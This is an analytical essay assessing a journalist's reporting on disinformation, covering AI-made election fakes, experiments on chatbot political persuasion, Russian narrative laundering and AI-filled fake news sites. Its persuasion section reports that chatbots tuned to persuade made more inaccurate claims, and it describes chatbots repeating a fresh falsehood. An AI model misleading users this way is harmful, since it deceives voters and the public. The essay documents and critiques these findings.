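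Another explanation for the vote is that Romanians were fed up with the parties in power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that in the first round of the rerun the electorate "sharply rejected" the governing coalition's candidate, and another nationalist, George Simion, finished ahead of Dan. This doesn't rule out TikTok's influence, since fabrications circulated in both contests, but it makes it harder to credit Georgescu's lead to AI. One could defend "decisive" because the operation led to the annulment and so to a different president, but the court would presumably have had the same grounds if people had written every post by hand.

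The passage on Germany has a similar weakness. OpenAI had found a Russian operation that used ChatGPT and ran an X account with 27,000 followers in support of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. Immediately after describing this, Myers and Thompson say that the party doubled its seats in parliament. They don't claim that the operation caused the gain, but the order of the sentences suggests it.

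A month later, Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published *Don't Panic (Yet)*, in which Simon and Altay (2025) argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on elections. They rely mostly on older research on how hard it is to change votes. One analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effects. Simon and Altay reason that if expensive professional campaigns achieve so little, cheaper fakes should not achieve much more. They also list other obstacles, such as party loyalty and the difficulty of reaching people in a crowded media environment.

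This is a strong argument about American general elections, where voters know the parties and most have already chosen one. It is weaker for a case like Georgescu's, where much of the electorate had hardly heard of the candidate and a burst of attention could matter more than persuasion. The Romanian operation may well have mattered, but the article doesn't show that AI made the difference.

Since then the volume of AI content has clearly grown. An analyst at the Brookings research institute, who agreed that AI had not derailed the 2024 elections, counted the corrective notes that X users write on posts. The share of notes mentioning AI generation rose from 1.5 per cent at the 2024 US election to between 7 and 8 per cent around the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in early 2026. This is a better measure than the panel's 215 cases because it is a share of all notes and can be followed over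 time. But it isn't a count of fakes, since users can wrongly dismiss real footage as AI-made, and it doesn't measure any effect on votes.

A case from the 2026 midterm campaign shows a route that Myers and Thompson hadn't described. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes a video that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The video, probably made with AI, appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. More than 850,000 people watched it on the first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

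The next morning NewsGuard found Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeating the false claim. Brandt attributes this to a "data void", the period after a falsehood appears online and before any reliable source has rebutted it. This helps explain why chatbots can do fairly well on a 30-question test about older stories but still fail on the first day of a new one, when a falsehood can do the most harm to a campaign. She argues that a claim seems more authoritative when a chatbot gives it as an answer, but neither the viewing figures nor NewsGuard's test shows whether anyone changed their vote.

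### Experiments on persuasion

In December 2025, Myers and Rosenbluth's *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* reported on two papers, one in Nature and one in Science, that tested whether AI changes minds by randomly assigning people to talk to it or not. For the Nature study, researchers in the United States, Canada and Poland had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in a recent national election. About one in ten Canadian and Polish participants went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

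The Science study dealt with issues and was much larger. In the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A chatbot then tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues, and they rated the statement again. A typical conversation moved the average rating by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

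Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made a chatbot persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person, a common fear about AI, added less than one point. Chatbots did best when told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which made them 27 per cent more persuasive than chatbots simply told to persuade. Myers and Rosenbluth also reported a trial in which chatbots that had to argue without facts lost about half their effect.

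The chatbots often got facts wrong, however. Myers and Rosenbluth wrote that the chatbots sometimes cited unsubstantiated evidence, and that those arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most changes that made a chatbot more persuasive also made it less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that almost 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

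When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The errors that persuasive chatbots make seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly, so these chatbots can spread misinformation even if nobody set out to deceive.

The most quotable finding was that a short chatbot conversation had roughly four times the effect of television advertisements from recent US presidential elections. If Simon and Altay are right that advertisements barely move voters, four times that effect may still be small. The comparison also covers only people who had the conversation, whereas a television campaign reaches millions who never asked for it. In a real election, both sides could use chatbots, so some of the effects would cancel out.

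Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University who took no part in either study, raised the most serious doubt. He told the Times that outside an experiment, campaigns would find it "very hard to persuade people even to engage" with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues say much the same in their preprint. Their participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have left after two and kept their fee, so talking politics with a chatbot doesn't seem to have bored them. But they had already signed up for a paid survey, unlike the voters a campaign would need to reach.

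Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots can move people to act as well as change their opinions. The chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the fact-heavy approach, which was the best at changing opinions, was the worst at getting people to sign, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed. So the results that Myers and Rosenbluth reported can't be converted directly into votes, and an experiment that measures only opinions could miss an effect on turnout.

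Chatbots' advantage over human persuaders also depends on the setting. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched chatbots against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and the chatbots moved opinion by 4.6 points more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the chatbots wrote almost 300 words at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that chatbots have less of an advantage where people exchange short messages.

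Porter's objection may also weaken over time. The same paper cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever controls one doesn't need to lure anyone into a conversation. Myers and Rosenbluth mentioned one such chatbot, Grok in Elon Musk's X, which they said was explicitly meant to reflect its owner's views. But in the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. An owner who wanted to influence users would therefore have a reason to hide the chatbot's slant.

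## Reports on false stories, the objections to them, and his own views

When Myers investigates a false story, he has to work out who started it and whether a government was behind it. Sometimes a government's own outlets spread the story openly. The source is harder to identify when the story first appears on an unknown website or is credited to a journalist who doesn't exist.

### China and the Russian version of the war

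In April 2022 Myers, Paul Mozur and John Liu reported that China was repeating Russian falsehoods about the war in Ukraine, in an article that The Japan Times (2022) reprinted. After Twitter put a warning on a Russian government post that denied the killing of civilians in Bucha, Frontline, an account associated with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, complained of censorship. A Communist Party newspaper said Russia had proved that the Bucha photographs were a hoax. A foreign ministry official posted a picture of neo-Nazis that had been doctored to include an American flag.

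The evidence linking China's government to the messages is strong, because its media and officials published all this under their own names. The evidence that Beijing and Moscow cooperated is weaker. The three reporters compared the timing, subjects and wording of the two countries' messages. For instance, Frontline and the Russian channel RT had used the same clips of American politicians joking about weapons and drones. But two state broadcasters can use the same clip because they watch each other. Formal agreements are better evidence of cooperation. According to a director at its parent company, the Russian outlet Sputnik had 17 agreements with big Chinese news organisations, which shared its articles over 2,500 times in 2021.

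The reporters wrote that the extent of any direct collusion on war propaganda "remains uncertain". That caution was right, since Gabuev and Kovachich (2021), in *The Contours and Limits of China-Russia Cooperation on Digital Propaganda*, had found that propagandists in the two countries shared goals and tactics but tended to work separately. China's messages also conflicted. An editor at the state-owned China Daily shared a post denying the Bucha massacre, and the next day a foreign ministry spokesman called the images from the town "disturbing".

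The article named Benjamin Norton, an American journalist, among several commentators whom both countries' state media featured. Norton had claimed that the United States sponsored a coup in Ukraine in 2014, which the article called a "conspiracy theory". Three days later Norton (2022), in *NYT Smears Journalist, Calls 2014 Ukraine Coup 'Conspiracy Theory'*, replied that none of the three reporters had asked him for comment. If so, that was a lapse, since they were accusing a named person of spreading a falsehood.

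Norton also complained that the 2022 article had left out his main evidence, a leaked phone call from early 2014 in which the American diplomat Victoria Nuland and the US ambassador discussed who should join Ukraine's next government. Nuland favoured Arseniy Yatsenyuk, who became prime minister days after President Viktor Yanukovych fell. The call is good evidence that American officials tried to influence the make-up of the new government, but it doesn't show that they organised the uprising. Still, the Times had reported on the recording in 2014, and the article should have mentioned it.

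A writer for Fair Observer thought the article's emphasis on RT's Kremlin funding would lead readers to assume that Putin had scripted Norton's words. The reporters didn't write that, and they offered no evidence that any government directed him. Norton's most useful point may be that Frontline's clip of him had 158 views when he wrote his reply, because the article documents in detail what China published but shows very little about how many people saw it.

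### Fake journalists and a former deputy in Moscow

In a 2024 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Russia's Network of Ghost Journalists*, Myers explained how he traces a story whose source is hidden. In August 2023 a man calling himself Mohammed Al-Alawi, an Egyptian investigative journalist, appeared on a YouTube channel with about nine followers. He showed a contract that supposedly proved that the mother-in-law of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a villa on the Red Sea for nearly $5 million. With help from researchers, Myers followed the story from there:

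- A couple of days later, Punch, a real Nigerian newspaper, carried it as paid content. Myers could find no trace of the author, or of the political scientist quoted in it, outside accounts of this story.
- The next day a Dutch activist who had appeared on Kremlin outlets posted it on X, and versions followed in French, Romanian and English.
- A little over a week after the video, Russian state television reported it.

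Researchers call this narrative laundering. By the time state media report the story, it looks as if other journalists have already checked it. A member of the family that owned the resort said no such sale had happened. In December new videos claimed that Al-Alawi had been beaten to death on Ukraine's orders, and Egypt's interior ministry said it had no evidence of that either. J.D. Vance, then a senator, alluded on a podcast to a similar tale that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts for $75 million.

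The interviewer, Micah Loewinger, asked how anyone knows such a story is Russian. "Often you don't know, to be honest," Myers replied. He looks at which outlets pick the story up and whether somebody created them to spread such stories. That is decent evidence of who spread a story, but only a hint of who invented it.

He had more evidence for his May 2024 profile of John Mark Dougan, which WLRN carried as *Once a sheriff's deputy in Florida, now a source of disinformation* (2024). Dougan, a former deputy sheriff, fled to Moscow in 2016 and received asylum. He is wanted in Florida on 21 charges of extortion and wiretapping. According to officials and researchers, he had built more than 160 websites that imitated American, British and French news outlets. Commercial AI tools filled the sites with tens of thousands of articles, which served as cover for a smaller number of planted falsehoods,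 including a claim that Zelensky had smuggled 300 kilograms of cocaine from Argentina.

Dougan denied running the sites, but researchers at Clemson University had found that one of them, DC Weekly, shared a domain and IP address with his personal website, his security business and a site he had run in Florida. Jose Lambiet, a friend of 20 years, told the Times that Dougan had admitted creating the sites. The technical records and Lambiet's account are independent, so the case that Dougan ran the network is strong.

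The evidence that Dougan worked for the Russian state was weaker. American and European officials attributed the planted stories to Russian intelligence agencies or Putin's administration, but the profile doesn't describe their evidence, and Dougan said he paid for everything himself. That October, The Washington Post reported on Russian documents showing that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had funded him. The documents are direct evidence of payment, which the profile lacked, though the European intelligence service that obtained them may have had its own reasons for sharing them. The Post also linked Dougan to a faked recording of Barack Obama, according to Bangor Daily News (2024).

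Much of the profile came from NewsGuard, the company behind the DeepSeek audit. NewsGuard was hardly neutral about Dougan, who admitted phoning its co-founder, Steven Brill, while posing as an FBI agent. The Times disclosed the call but was less careful with NewsGuard's figures. It reported that more than 37 million people had seen Dougan's stories. *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* (Sadeghi, 2024), the NewsGuard report behind that number, gives 37 million views. One person can account for many views, so the audience could have been much smaller.

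### The killing of Charlie Kirk

A similar problem with numbers affected Myers's article on the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist whom a gunman shot at a Utah university in September 2025. A week later Myers wrote in The New York Times (2025) that Russia, Iran and China had spread "thousands of false or incendiary claims" about it. NewsGuard had counted 6,200 mentions of Kirk in the three countries' official media, but that total would have included accurate mentions, such as a state news agency's correct report of the suspect's arrest. In *US adversaries stoke Kirk conspiracy theories, researchers warn*, a report for the news agency AFP, Chopra (2025) also wrote of thousands of false claims.

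The part about China drew the most detailed objection. Myers gave one example of a falsehood, a post by what he called a "pro-China account on X" saying that the man charged with the killing had donated $224 to Trump's 2020 campaign. The donor was someone else with the same name. *How did "China Use Kirk's Murder to Stoke Conspiracy Theories and Division"?*, in the newsletter Pekingnology, pointed out that the account constantly mocks the Chinese Communist Party. The post also seemed to be copied from an American podcaster whose version had far more views.

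This objection is mostly right. Mocking the party doesn't prove that an account is independent of it, but Myers offered no evidence connecting this one to Beijing. NewsGuard's count doesn't establish a connection either, because the article doesn't break it down by country or separate true mentions from false ones.

There is other evidence that China used the killing. Forward Kentucky's *Foreign disinformation about Charlie Kirk's killing seeks to widen US divisions* reported that bots linked to Beijing presented the killing as proof that the United States was violent and dysfunctional. This is propaganda, but it is a hostile opinion rather than disinformation. Myers himself wrote that China had "not inaccurately" portrayed the country as deeply divided.

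The Week's *China points out the 'truth' to New York Times* reported that China's foreign ministry said it opposed "spreading false information to slander China". Global Times accused the American media of looking for foreign scapegoats. Russia and Iran have also denied targeting Americans with disinformation, Sentinel Colorado reported. Such denials are unconvincing without evidence, and the article's claims about those two countries are better supported. RT repeated an unsubstantiated claim that people near Kirk had signalled to the gunman, and Iran blamed Israel's secret service.

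Still, the Global Times complaint overlaps with the view of an American expert, Darren Linvill of Clemson, who said there was little evidence that the foreign messages were reaching Americans. "It's not the Russians, it's us," he told NPR in Michigan Public's *Foreign influencers are doing their best to spin the Charlie Kirk assassination*. A video by an RT journalist had 46,000 views after a week, while one that an American influencer posted the same day had more than 780,000. Myers did mention the "deluge" of false claims from domestic sources, but only after several paragraphs on the foreign ones.

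### False claims in Trump's second term

In domestic politics, it is usually clear who made a claim but harder to establish their intent. In their March 2025 article *In his second term, Trump fuels a 'machinery' of misinformation*, Myers and Thompson argued that the president and his advisers were "effectively institutionalizing disinformation". Their main example was White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt's announcement that the government had blocked a $50 million contract for condoms in Gaza.

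The claim was false. The federal grants to prevent sexually transmitted diseases in Gaza were for a province of Mozambique with that name. The annual report of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, showed no spending on contraceptives in the Palestinian territory in the 2023 fiscal year. The charity that held a large medical grant there said it had never provided condoms.

The two reporters acknowledge that some of the administration's false statements may be exaggerations or honest mistakes, and that others only "arguably" count as disinformation. Their best evidence of intent is that Trump was still repeating the condom claim on 19 February, long after news organisations had debunked it, and had doubled the sum to $100 million. Other examples are weaker, such as the agriculture secretary Brooke Rollins's boast that she had cancelled a $600,000 study of transgender men's menstrual cycles.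 The grant was for research on natural fibres in hygiene products, but its proposal mentioned transgender men once, so Rollins may have misread it. It would have been safer to call all of these claims misinformation.

They also overstate the condom story's reach and effect. Posts that mentioned it "in any way" had 111 million views on X in a day, but those included posts that debunked it. They write that this and other falsehoods "paved the way" for deep cuts to USAID, but offer no evidence that the administration would have spared the agency without them.

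The headline's "machinery" comes from a lecture by Kate Starbird, a disinformation scholar at the University of Washington, whose full phrase, "machinery of bullshit", was printed in the NZ Herald. Starbird had been a defendant since 2023 in a lawsuit brought by a conservative group then led by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller. Myers knew this because he had reported on the lawsuit. Being sued doesn't make her wrong, but the article should have mentioned it.

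### The dispute over disinformation research

That earlier report, *GOP Targets Researchers Who Study Disinformation Ahead of 2024 Election* (Myers and Frenkel, 2023), described pressure on researchers from Congress and the courts. The House Judiciary Committee, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, sent scores of letters and subpoenas to universities, think tanks and companies, seeking records going back to 2015. At Stanford, its demands extended to student volunteers. Missouri and Louisiana had sued the Biden administration, and Miller's group, America First Legal, sued researchers directly. The American Political Science Association's *Statement on Disinformation Legal Challenges* (APSA, 2023) condemned the campaign and linked to the article.

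Myers had a stake in this, since he depends on this kind of research. One of the universities under scrutiny was Clemson, whose researchers later studied the fictitious yacht journalist and helped expose Dougan.

The two states argued that officials had cajoled or coerced Twitter, Facebook and other platforms into removing posts by threatening new legislation, and that the platforms were therefore carrying out government censorship. Internal messages that Elon Musk released after buying Twitter showed officials urging the company to act against accounts, but not ordering it to. Myers and Sheera Frenkel wrote that no evidence of coercion had emerged.

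Two weeks later a federal judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, sided with the states and barred many contacts between officials and platforms. An appeals court then undid most of his order, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the rest, according to Masnick in *disinformation research*. The Supreme Court ruled on standing, the plaintiffs' right to bring the case, finding that they hadn't shown that pressure from officials caused the platforms to suppress their posts. It did not decide whether officials had ever coerced the platforms, though Masnick, a fierce critic of the plaintiffs, treats the outcome as proof that there was no censorship.

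By July 2026 Doughty had also dismissed the lawsuit against the researchers, for much the same reason. His opinion supports part of each side's account. Researchers had sent platforms reports about The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing site whose founder was a plaintiff, and had sometimes recommended removing its posts. The companies decided for themselves, and sometimes replied that the content broke no rules. By then, Masnick writes, the Stanford Internet Observatory had effectively shut down and many of the researchers had cut back their work or changed jobs.

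Soave (2024), in *Misinformation Watchdogs Keep Failing Upward*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that misinformation experts themselves get things wrong. He cited Nina Jankowicz, whom the Department of Homeland Security chose to run its misinformation task force, for treating a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop as Russian disinformation. He added that a non-profit group had flagged the theory that Covid came from a laboratory as racist and conspiratorial. If a platform follows mistaken advice, it can silence someone who is right, even if nobody forced it to act. The court rulings don't address this problem, and Myers and Frenkel don't mention such mistakes in their article. But Soave goes too far when he accuses the watchdogs of using the government to "extort" platforms.

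### What Myers thinks

Soon after the 2024 election, Myers told PEN America that disinformation had shaped the debate, but added, "I'm not sure I would say it decided the outcome". He cited the false story that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating cats and dogs, which resonated with people who had legitimate concerns about immigration. His answer was more cautious than what he and Thompson wrote seven months later about AI's "decisive role" in Romania. He also said that the line between disinformation and opinion "isn't always so stark", which fairly describes the problem with the China part of his Kirk article.

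Myers said on the radio that a false story can succeed without tipping an election or a Senate vote, because it "simply has to enter the discourse". When Loewinger brought up Ukraine's real problems with corruption, Myers said the phrasing of the question reflected the success of the Russian narrative. Loewinger objected, and Myers agreed that the question was valid. By Myers's standard, it would be hard for a Russian campaign to fail, since people were discussing Ukrainian corruption long before the stories about yachts and villas.

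Myers believes Russia now sees itself in an existential fight with the West. In his view, it has revived the Soviet practice of "active measures", covert work to sway opinion abroad, and wants to discredit the United States as a functioning democracy. This fits Myers's portrait of Putin as sincere in his grievances.

Myers doesn't think the quality of American journalism is in crisis. He worries more that its market is shrinking and that it reaches fewer people, many of whom now get their news through someone else's opinion on social media. He advises reporters to keep reporting, and to listen to people who distrust them without trying to change their minds. He called media literacy, libraries and talking to neighbours "great ideas" but "kind of not practical". He didn't explain why, and admitted that he wasn't sure he had a solution either.

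Myers has taken no known public position on AI regulation or AI's wider risks. In the radio interview, he said only that AI lets Russia create entire websites and write more convincing articles at scale.
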